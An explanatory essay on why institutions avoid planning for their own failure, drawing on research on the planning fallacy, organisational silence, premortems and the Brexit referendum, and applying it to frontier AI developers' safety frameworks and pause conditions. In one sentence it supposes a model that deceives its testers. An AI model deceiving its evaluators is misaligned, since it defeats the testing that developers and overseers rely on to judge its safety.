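# Why institutions avoid planning for their own failure, and what AI developers' contingency plans say

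## What planning for failure means, and which failures AI developers face

A contingency plan sets out what an organisation will do if its main plan fails. Banks and power companies write such plans, and researchers in disaster studies, psychology and corporate governance have long asked why so many organisations either lack one or have one that could not work. The same question now applies to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) points out that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies are still building it, expecting to make their systems safe and to stay at or near the front of the field, but they could be wrong about either.

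### Prevention, incident response and contingency planning

People use "planning for failure" for three different activities. Prevention lowers the chance that something goes wrong. Incident response deals with a particular problem after it occurs, to restore normal operations. Contingency planning, as used here, assumes that normal operations won't return, because the strategy itself has failed.

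Suppose a small insurance broker arranges cover for local shops and lives on the commission. To prevent trouble, the owners spread their business over several insurers and back up their records every night. When the computer system fails, they respond to the incident by taking calls on paper while a technician restores the backup, and the office is back to normal within two days. But if the shops move to price-comparison websites and commission no longer covers salaries, a backup won't help. The owners need to know at what bank balance they will stop taking clients, who will look after the existing policies, and how they will pay the staff who stay to finish the work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises such brokers in the UK, urges firms in *Assessing liquidity for orderly wind-down* to check whether they would have the capital, cash, knowledge and staff to close without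 harming clients.

In a real decline, one activity leads into the next. A firm under strain first cuts costs, then tries something more drastic to save itself, and winds down only if the rescue fails. The FCA's *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022) charts that sequence and a variant in which the firm starts to wind down too late, having already spent the money it needed. Rescue and wind-down draw on the same cash, so a management team that sees every setback as another incident to recover from will tend to spend it all on rescue.

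### The five-part test

Five questions help show whether a contingency plan would work or only states good intentions. They fairly closely match what the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), expects of smaller banks. The PRA's *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* requires a bank to work out in advance how it would leave the business while it can still pay its debts, however unlikely or distant an exit seems.

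| Part | Question | Nearest item in the PRA's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What observation sets the plan in motion? | Solvent exit indicators |
| Action | What does the organisation then do? | Solvent exit actions |
| Authority | Who decides, and can others block the decision? | Governance and decision-making, with a named executive accountable |
| Resources | What money, people and time does the action need, and will they still be there? | Resources and costs |
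| Rehearsal | Has anyone tried it out? | Assurance, such as a review by internal auditors or outside specialists |

The last row matches least closely, because a paper review falls short of a drill. The PRA also asks banks to list the barriers to an exit and to plan what they will tell depositors and staff. Both are counted here as parts of the action.

A plan can fail because a single part is missing. Without a trigger, it starts too late or not at all. When the FCA examined some of the largest firms in several markets during the COVID-19 pandemic, it found that some relied on qualitative statements instead of a number, and others set thresholds unrelated to the cost of winding down. The FCA recommends that a firm needing £5 million to wind down consider doing so when its cash falls to £5 million. A numerical trigger also shifts the burden of proof, because once the firm reaches it, the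 board has to show why the firm should carry on. Under a vague trigger, somebody has to show why it should stop.

The action has to be possible when the organisation needs it. Some subsidiaries in the FCA's review depended on contracts that their parent company held with suppliers, and planned to transfer those contracts to themselves during a wind-down. The FCA judged this unlikely to work because such transfers take a lot of time and effort, so the firms had to address the problem while business was still normal. Where a subsidiary's parent was overseas, its UK board might also have little or no power over decisions elsewhere in the group, so it could reach its own trigger and be unable to act on it.

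Resources are the part of a plan that planners most easily take for granted, and the event that triggers the plan may also destroy them. Many firms in the FCA's review assumed that they would enter a wind-down with roughly the cash they held in good times. In Texas, the electricity grid operator would depend after a total blackout on a few "blackstart" units, because most large power stations need electricity to start. *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and other grid bodies, reports that the operator had confirmed by simulation that it had enough of these units. A footnote adds that the simulations assumed an uninterrupted supply of natural gas during the blackout. Most of the units burn gas, and the gas industry relies on electricity. When FERC presented the study, it noted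 that the winter storm of February 2021 had made some blackstart units unavailable.

Rehearsal exposes assumptions of this kind. The required test of a blackstart unit ends when the unit puts power onto a dead connection point. Some Texas companies went further and energised the transmission line and the next power station along it. The FERC study found that companies that did extra testing and training used the results to correct their restoration plans. It also recommended that units with a backup fuel prove they can start on that fuel alone.

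Outsiders can apply the test only to what an organisation publishes, and a missing part may exist in a confidential document. But a company that wants others to rely on its plan gives them little to rely on if it keeps the trigger or the decision-maker secret.

### Frontier developers, alignment and safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the main duties in California's AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that this covers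 about five to eight companies.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a problem because developers train a model on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the tests they then run may miss something. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its first safety policy, it distinguished catastrophes caused by people who deliberately misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, from those caused by models acting on their own against their designers' intent. Only the second kind is a failure of alignment, so a perfectly obedient model would still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

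A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now goes by the name METR. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy has five components:

- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to go on;
- protections, the safeguards that the company needs at its current level;
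- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warnings;
- response, including whether the company is ready to pause;
- accountability, so that others can check whether it keeps its word.

METR gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users inside and outside the company from getting that help, and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it could not block the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was strong enough.

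Most of this is prevention. The part that resembles a contingency plan describes what the company does when the safeguards are not ready or do not work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks as they stood that December. All twelve described safeguards for releasing models. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

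Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the underlying idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Governments did more to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China among the signatories. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

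*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the document archive AGORA reproduces, covers much of the five-part test. Companies committed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable (a trigger) and to say what they would do if a model reached them (an action), up to not developing or deploying the model at all. They also committed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, but not to rehearse a halt. They may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, though they should share more with their governments.

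Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The practice was voluntary at first but is now partly a legal duty in California and the European Union. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as the deadlines approached.

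Frameworks change often, so any description of one needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

### The two cases, and why they interact

In the first case, the developer cannot make its models safe. Its corrections keep failing, or it can no longer tell whether they have worked. If a model deceives its testers, but engineers find the cause, retrain it and release it a month late, the company has handled an incident and its strategy has not failed. Developers have seen the possibility of failure from the beginning. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its safeguards for more advanced models might depend on unsolved research problems. METR thought that the science needed for the most extreme capabilities might take a long and unpredictable time, so a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause.

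The trigger is harder to set here than for a bank or a broker, because alignment has no measure that everyone reads the same way, as they do a bank balance. METR conceded that tests for catastrophic risks were very new and might miss real warnings or raise constant false alarms. A developer may therefore drift into the first case with no single day on which the evidence became decisive.

In the second case, a rival reaches more capable AI first. Companies often overtake one another, so this becomes serious only when the developer cannot catch up. That could happen if the rival's AI takes over much of the work of AI research and so speeds up the development of its own successors, a possibility that METR's 2023 paper raised. Any company that fell behind in this way would lose revenue. A company that justifies building a dangerous technology on the ground that careful developers should be at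 the front would also lose that justification.

The obvious response to a model that cannot be made safe is to stop, but a developer that stops while others continue falls behind, so planning for the first failure can cause the second. METR warned in its 2023 paper that if cautious companies slow down while incautious ones go as fast as they can, safety policies could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Economists call this a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them stop, yet each has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. They consider the problem real.

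How strongly the argument counts against stopping depends partly on the size of the developer's lead and who its rivals are. A developer six months ahead can pause for two months and still be first, while one level with its rivals cannot. But a developer that counts on its lead to allow a pause may wrongly assume the lead will last, just as a company may wrongly assume that the cash it holds in a good year will still be there to fund a wind-down in a bad one. If the rivals are at least as careful, falling behind them harms the company much more than it harms the public. Some rivals, however, are outside the system of commitments. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not among the twelve companies with frameworks, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that its latest models would also fall below California's computing threshold.

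The collective action argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but others might react to a company that stops, because giving up revenue is evidence that it believes the danger is real. Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred action on the shared problem in a way that a published report on the risks would not. No frontier developer has tried this, so the size of the effect is a guess.

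A close rival also makes a developer more likely to miss an alignment failure, because the developer has less time to test its models and less reason to delay one over an ambiguous result. Both triggers can then occur at once, one requiring a halt and the other requiring speed. Two plans written separately would give the company contradictory instructions, so it has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

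METR's answer in 2023 was that a developer might continue if it believed the risks from others' progress were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. METR did not specify who should judge whether the alternatives had run out. If the developer judges this itself, the decision falls to the people with the most to lose by stopping.

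## Why people inside an organisation do not discuss its failure

The exception METR would allow depends on people inside the company noticing that their approach is failing and telling someone who can act on it. Research on other organisations offers four reasons why people often do neither. They underestimate how badly their own plans can go, keep bad news from their superiors, fall back on habit when a threat arrives, and treat some outcomes as unmentionable. None of the studies below involved an AI developer, so they suggest problems to look for in one but do not show that those problems exist there.

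### The planning fallacy

In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy. People who commit it are confident that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

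Their explanation is that forecasters can use both the details of a task and how long similar tasks took before, but people planning their own work rely mostly on the details. They imagine one step following another until the job is done, which leaves no obvious place for an illness or a strike that could delay it.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* on work that mattered to the people doing it. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three forecasts of the day they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

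| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had not handed in a thesis when the records ended two semesters later.

The last row matters most for contingency planning. More than half the students missed their own worst-case date. The average overrun of about a week could be chance in so small a group, but an organisation that sizes its reserves by asking its own staff to imagine a bad outcome should not expect much of a margin. All three questions also assumed that the student would finish and asked only when, so the forecasts did not allow for the four who still had no finished thesis.

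Students who predicted a later date generally finished later, so a manager could use such estimates to rank projects by finish date even if every estimate was badly wrong.

In four further studies, Buehler and colleagues looked at what people were thinking when they made these predictions. Students who spoke their thoughts aloud talked mainly about their plans for the task and seldom about earlier tasks. When they explained why past work had been late, they blamed temporary outside circumstances, which gave them no reason to expect the same again. The optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the new forecast. Other people predicting when a student would finish drew more on that student's record and overestimated how long the work would take.

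Most of this evidence concerns individuals and small jobs, but some concerns organisations. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take. The engineers made those estimates jointly, though, and groups can be more extreme than their members. Large public projects are weaker evidence than they seem, because their sponsors may understate the cost on purpose to win approval, a motive the students did not have.

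An AI developer would find the remedy hard to apply, because connecting a forecast to past experience requires a set of similar projects. Buehler and colleagues list the difficulty of finding such a set among the reasons people ignore the past. Nobody has a record of how long it takes to align highly capable AI systems. A developer could use its own record of missed research deadlines, or of safeguards that arrived after the models they were meant for, but its staff can explain each of those as a special case, as the students did.

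### Organisational silence

Someone in the company may still see the trouble coming. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold what they know about problems. They described this silence as a pattern across the whole workforce, too widespread to be explained by a few timid individuals.

In their account, the silence begins with managers. Senior people feel threatened by criticism, especially from below, and many also believe that employees act in their own interest, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. They therefore ask for little feedback and treat objections to a plan as resistance to change, and employees notice. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, describes how a whole office can learn from one incident to keep quiet. Someone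 disagrees with management and later misses an expected promotion, and colleagues connect the two whether or not the link is real. Managers then hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees with them.

They expected silence to be worse where the top team has been together for a long time, where there are many layers of hierarchy, and where competition is intense and resources are shrinking. An organisation whose strategy is failing often meets the last condition, so its managers may stop hearing bad news when they most need it.

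The 2000 paper proposed a theory but did not test it. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) provides the best-known evidence, based on interviews with 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Most of those who could speak only about some things could discuss their own tasks and projects but not the organisation's wider problems, which would include a failing strategy. Just over a third of the whole sample had kept quiet about concerns over how the organisation worked or performed, including some about its financial health.

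People gave several reasons for staying silent. Thirty per cent feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they needed for their work. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. Fear of punishment, including losing a job or a promotion, came up in 22.5% of the interviews, and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. A rule against retaliation would therefore not address most of these reasons. Even if it stopped a manager from firing an engineer who says the safety work is failing, colleagues could still stop inviting that engineer to meetings.

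This silence also hides how many people share a doubt. Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, testified that knowledge of its shaky finances was widespread but people were too intimidated to raise the problem. Some employees of AI developers have made their doubts public, but this is little evidence about the colleagues who stayed quiet.

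These percentages cannot be generalised to all workplaces, because the 40 participants were part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors. The researchers also could not check whether the participants' fears were justified, but this matters less for predicting silence, since people act on the consequences they expect.

### Threat-rigidity

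Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in 1981 that a visible crisis often makes matters worse rather than ending the silence, even though there is no longer much to hide. Their theory applies when people believe an outside event is about to harm their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) used this definition of threat in their study of a company cutting its workforce. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, people then attend to less information and use fewer channels to get it, and control moves upwards into fewer hands. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it knows best.

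On this theory, the insurance broker whose customers are moving to comparison websites would call old clients and trim the office budget, because that worked in earlier slumps. The owner would take over decisions that the staff used to make, and would hear less from the people who answer the phones. This makes a contingency plan hard to follow, because it calls for an unfamiliar action when a familiar one is most attractive.

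The histories of two American railroads fit the pattern. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) describes Barr and colleagues' analysis of 25 years of the companies' letters to shareholders. The railroad that survived adjusted its strategy as conditions changed. The other made no fundamental change until it was close to bankruptcy, then changed everything too late to be saved. However, two companies are too few to establish a rule, and attachment to old ideas, rather than threat, could explain the delay.

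Experimental results are mixed. The psychologists Turner and Pratkanis tested the theory of groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its doubts, and they list failure to develop contingency plans among groupthink's supposed symptoms. They found that groups with a ready excuse for failure made better decisions than groups without one, which suggests that poor decisions come partly from a threat to the group's good opinion of itself. But according to a summary by the Simons Center, Driskell and Salas found in 1991 that stress made group leaders and members more receptive to information from others, which is nearly the opposite of what threat-rigidity predicts.

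The 1981 paper assembled existing research and added no new data. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the work that followed and concluded that scholars had cited the theory far more than they had developed it. It called for research on which threats produce rigidity, under what conditions, and whether rigidity harms the organisation. Rigidity can be the right response to a threat the organisation has met before. The theory is a reason to write the plan before a crisis, but it is too imprecise to predict how a particular company will behave in one.

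### Taboo scenarios

People resist considering some possibilities even when nobody is under pressure. Paul Schoemaker and Philip Tetlock, professors at the Wharton business school, called these taboo scenarios in a 2012 article. Wharton@Work's *Taboo Scenarios* (2011), which previewed the article, gives the space shuttle *Challenger* and the collapse of the American subprime mortgage market as examples. In both cases, people had many warnings that they were unwilling to confront, including data on failures of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets.

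The taboo arises when a possible future conflicts with the beliefs or values that hold the organisation together. Members then filter out signals that do not fit and stay quiet to preserve harmony. This differs a little from ordinary silence because the taboo can keep a group from working out what an outcome would involve, whereas an employee who thinks the boss is incompetent knows what the problem is and decides not to mention it. Schoemaker thought the emotional barriers were often harder to overcome than the intellectual ones.

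People at companies with a strong sense of purpose seem more likely to avoid discussing failure. If they joined an AI developer because they believed a careful company leading the field would make the technology safer, a plan for failing to make its models safe also calls into question their reason for working there. Executives have further reasons to avoid the subject because of how investors, courts and customers would react.

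The evidence for this idea is the weakest of the four. Schoemaker and Tetlock's examples are well-known disasters, chosen because the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would also count the alarming scenarios that organisations ignored without coming to harm, and compare how often the taboo scenarios and the others came true. Many people will recognise the pattern from work, but these examples do not show how common it is.

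They suggest presenting a bad scenario as a tentative hypothesis, so that people can discuss it without endorsing it. They also advise leaders to air views that differ from their own, reward people who speak frankly, and collect examples of past taboos to show staff that any organisation can have them.

### What premortems achieve

The premortem is a procedure for following that advice. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each team member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until they have read them all. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

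This might help people speak up because naming a weakness becomes the task, so the person who names one is no longer seen as a complainer. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that it would not run properly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

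Advocates of the premortem often say that it improves people's ability to foresee problems by 30%. The number comes from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. In *The premortem*, Collins compared Klein's account of the study with the study itself. Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened improves by 30% the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The study found that people who imagined an outcome as certain produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their result does not show that people became better at foreseeing problems.

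Later studies come closer to the popular claim. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. Once the students had proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The study measured confidence, so it cannot show whether the plan had improved or the students were reassuring themselves after a fright.

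Premortems did improve quality in a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the premortem teams higher on risks that were both original and plausible. Those teams also found more of the serious surprises that the real project's planners had missed. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 premortems on real projects over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. It reported that the technique had greatly helped teams to identify risks.

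It is less certain that people then act differently. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined success. They also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck. When offered a chance to improve the result, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, they were no more likely than other participants to take it.

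Real teams can similarly identify a risk without removing its cause. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, starting year-long projects. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs. They were much more willing to add precautions to the plan.

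That result points to a limit in the method. In a premortem, the team explains an imagined failure so that it can prevent a real one. The team does not work out what the organisation should do after the failure, who would decide, or how much money would be left. An AI developer could run an excellent premortem on its alignment research, fix twenty weaknesses, and still have no contingency plan. To get one, the leader of the exercise would have to tell the team to assume that the fixes had failed too.

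### The case for not making a backup plan

One argument for not planning for failure is that people may work harder when they have nothing to fall back on. Shin and Milkman tested this in *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Pursuit* (2016). In their experiments, people who did well enough at unscrambling sentences could win a free snack or leave early. The researchers asked some participants to think beforehand about other ways to get free food or make good use of their time if they missed the reward, and these participants did worse on the task. The researchers attributed much of the difference to people wanting the reward less when they had an alternative in mind.

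A chief executive could reasonably worry about the same effect. If researchers knew that the company had a detailed plan for abandoning its approach to alignment, they might put less effort into that approach, and some might start looking for other jobs. Wright and colleagues also note that several scholars see benefits in strategic inertia when conditions are stable, because it keeps managers from making expensive changes to a strategy that suits those conditions.

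But unscrambling sentences for a snack is very different from running a company. The task was short, the same person made the backup plan and did the work, success depended mainly on effort, and failure had almost no consequences. Where failure could be catastrophic, being ready may be worth a modest loss of effort. An organisation can also assign the plan for failure to people who are not pursuing the main goal. A strategy also needs more than effort. Turner and Pratkanis's groups made better decisions when they had an excuse for failing. An excuse is not a backup plan, but together the two results suggest that lowering the stakes may reduce effort on a routine task while improving judgement on a difficult one, and deciding to stop a failing programme depends mostly on judgement.

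So the experiments on backup plans support being careful about who makes the plan and when. They are a poor reason for having none.

### When talking about failure changes what managers do

Wright and colleagues compared two companies whose senior managers discussed unwelcome futures in scenario exercises, in which a team constructs several plausible futures and tests its strategy against each. One exercise led to a new strategy, but the other produced no result. The researchers had interviewed the managers beforehand with the same seven questions, so they could look for differences that already existed.

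To interpret the answers they used a theory of decisions under stress by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. It runs through four questions:

- Are the risks serious if we carry on? If not, people carry on calmly.
- Are the risks serious if we change? If not, they change calmly.
- Is there a realistic hope of finding something better? If not, they avoid the decision. They put it off, pass it to someone else or exaggerate the merits of what they already do.
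- Is there time to look? If not, they panic. If there is, they search carefully and weigh what they find.

Careful search therefore needs an unusual combination. People have to be worried, but also hopeful and not too rushed.

The unsuccessful exercise took place at a large corporation that the researchers call Beta Co. Its nine senior managers knew that new technology threatened their main product, and one expected the company to be gone in ten years if nothing changed. They also felt ill-equipped to enter other businesses, and an experimental venture had gone badly. In interviews, some said there was plenty of time, and one said, "The board faces a key decision, not us." The scenarios then showed that technology would eventually replace the main product, and none of the managers' alternative strategies worked in every scenario. Beta Co. kept its existing strategy. The researchers thought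 the exercise had revived distress that the managers had only superficially relieved by avoiding the problem.

The managers of CBC Co., a whisky bottler in Glasgow, began in a better mood. They wanted to bottle 25% more and considered the firm's flexibility a strength. In the second workshop, an outsider brought in by the researchers questioned this. The managers worked out that CBC was carrying its suppliers' and customers' risks, because it paid for large stocks of bottles and labels and constantly rearranged production for customers who ordered at short notice. One of them said the idea had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience". They took a proposal to the group's board. About eighteen months after the exercise, the director of whisky operations described how CBC had changed from an independent bottler into the unit that managed supply for the whole group.

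The researchers sorted statements from the earlier interviews into the categories of the theory:

| What the statement expressed | Beta Co. | CBC Co. |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk in keeping the strategy | 12% | 23% |
| No serious risk in keeping it | 0% | 40% |
| Serious risk in changing it | 10% | 0% |
| Realistic hope of a better strategy | 0% | 10% |
| No realistic hope of one | 16% | 1% |
| Putting off the choice | 16% | 2% |
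| Passing responsibility to others | 6% | 7% |
| Exaggerating the merits of the current strategy | 11% | 4% |
| Poor use of information or little planning for what might happen | 29% | 13% |

Managers at both companies talked about the risks of their strategy, and CBC's did so more often, mostly because they depended on two large customers. Unlike Beta's managers, none of CBC's described a change of course as dangerous, and several thought they could do better. Managers at the two companies passed responsibility upwards about equally often, though CBC's had a good excuse, since their parent company did make the large decisions.

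Wright and colleagues acknowledge that two cases can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. The companies also differed in leadership, competence and power over their markets. The researchers chose the theory before they sorted the CBC statements, and they call their reading of the statements subjective. They measured success by whether managers engaged with the problem and changed course, not by whether the company later did well.

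A less psychological reading of Beta Co. is that its managers may have been right to doubt that a better strategy existed. The exercise gave them no reason to think otherwise. Even so, they could have planned for the decline by deciding at what level of sales to stop investing, what to sell first and how to treat the remaining staff and customers. A company can plan a decent end to its business even if it has no way to save it, which is the point of the wind-down plans that the FCA asks for.

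If the explanation is correct, managers are readiest to discuss failure while they still have an acceptable alternative. Once they feel trapped, a warning on its own may only make them more defensive. An AI developer may think it dangerous to continue but also dangerous to stop, because less careful rivals would take the lead. Such a developer is already much closer to Beta Co.'s position than to CBC's. More evidence about the risks would not change that, so the developer would need to prepare an option between the two, such as an agreement with rivals to slow down together, before the warning came.

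## When admitting that failure is possible is itself costly

Even unbiased managers who can discuss failure calmly may decide not to write a plan for it, because the plan itself could hurt them. If it leaks, it can weaken their position with voters, rivals or the other side in a negotiation, and frighten the lenders, staff and customers they depend on. A court can also treat it as proof that they knew about a danger.

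Companies have particular reason to worry about admitting they could fail, because they need other people to believe in their future. Beckert (2021), in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination*, argues that firms use strategic plans, technology forecasts and business plans to persuade investors, customers, employees and regulators to act as if a particular future will arrive. Nobody can check such a forecast in advance, so it works only while people find it credible. Publishing a plan for the company's failure gives them a reason to doubt it.

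### A plan that could leak: the 2016 Brexit referendum

On 23 June 2016 the UK voted by 51.89% to 48.11% to leave the European Union. The government had campaigned to stay, and its policy was that departments should not plan for losing. It allowed one exception, a plan by the Treasury and the Bank of England to steady the financial markets.

Two weeks after the vote, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, told MPs that ministers had discussed before the campaign whether to plan for a Leave vote and had decided not to (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, transcript, 2016). Opponents were already calling his warnings about a Leave vote scaremongering. If officials had prepared evidence of the likely consequences and it had become public, he said, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign".

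A leak could also have hurt the government in the opposite way, though Hammond did not mention this. A detailed plan might have suggested that leaving was manageable, at a time when ministers were telling voters how damaging it would be.

Crispin Blunt, who chaired the committee, replied that civil servants make substantial preparations for a possible new government at every general election, and "None of that stuff ever leaks." Sir Simon McDonald, the Foreign Office's most senior official, answered that an election was different because it could bring in a completely different government. That explains why the preparations are needed, but not why they stay secret or do so little harm. The reason is probably that civil servants make them at every election, so nobody can conclude from them that ministers expect to lose. An order to prepare for a Leave vote would have been unusual, and people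 could have taken it as a sign that ministers expected to lose.

Before the 1975 referendum on membership of the European Communities, however, the Cabinet Office planned for withdrawal. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) calls this planning "fairly intensive". Officials worked out how long withdrawal would take to negotiate, what it would cost, and what would happen to tariffs and farm subsidies. The committee found no adequate reason for refusing to do the same in 2016. It also criticised the government for spending £9.3 million on a leaflet urging every household to vote Remain, which makes the worry about appearing to intervene less convincing.

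The fear of leaks was realistic. The Japan Times' *U.K. government will give Parliament initial Brexit analysis* (2018) reports that a leaked official analysis put pressure on the next prime minister, Theresa May, and that one of her ministers suggested disregarding the analysis. Later, according to The Independent's *Brexit*, a photograph of a document in someone's hand revealed "Operation Yellowhammer", the codename for planning to leave without a deal. But both leaks happened after the vote, when Brexit dominated the government's work, so they are weak evidence of how likely a leak was before the vote.

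On 20 July 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee called the refusal to plan "gross negligence". The MPs concluded that it had worsened the uncertainty after the vote, made the new government's task substantially harder and left that government to catch up (Foster 2016, *Brexit*).

Oliver Letwin, the minister who had to begin the work, defended the policy in another hearing, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). He argued that only a new prime minister could choose a negotiating strategy, so an earlier plan would have been useless. Blunt pointed out that David Cameron had said he would stay on as prime minister whatever the result. Letwin's own account of his work counts more strongly against his argument. He was assembling a team, collecting facts about trade barriers in each sector and writing papers that set out options without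 choosing between them. He was also looking for trade negotiators, whom the UK lacked because the EU had negotiated on its behalf. None of this committed a future prime minister to anything, and officials could have started it months earlier.

Both ministers said that the plan for the financial markets had worked, though they had an interest in saying so. Letwin added that the Chancellor and the Governor of the Bank had been open about preparing it. So ministers were willing to be seen preparing for a Leave vote where they expected it to do damage within hours.

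Preparing openly for failure can even help. By March 2017 the government was threatening to walk away from negotiations if the EU offered a bad deal. The Foreign Affairs Committee said that planning for no deal was all the more urgent if the threat was serious (quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *Foreign Affairs Committee Article 50 dereliction of duty to fail to plan*, 2017). A negotiator with no other option cannot credibly threaten to leave, so a plan for the talks to fail would have strengthened the government's position. In 2016, by contrast, ministers had feared that planning for a referendum defeat would weaken it.

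The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes in any future referendum. If they always did so, a leaked plan would reveal little about what ministers expected.

### A warning that frightens: going-concern opinions

The best evidence on whether talk of failure can cause failure comes from company audits. An auditor who thinks a company may not survive the coming year issues a going-concern opinion, and a listed American company must disclose it. Lenders may then withdraw credit, and some loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate. Rating agencies may downgrade the company's debt, and customers may move to a competitor. The warning could therefore cause the failure of a company that would otherwise have survived.

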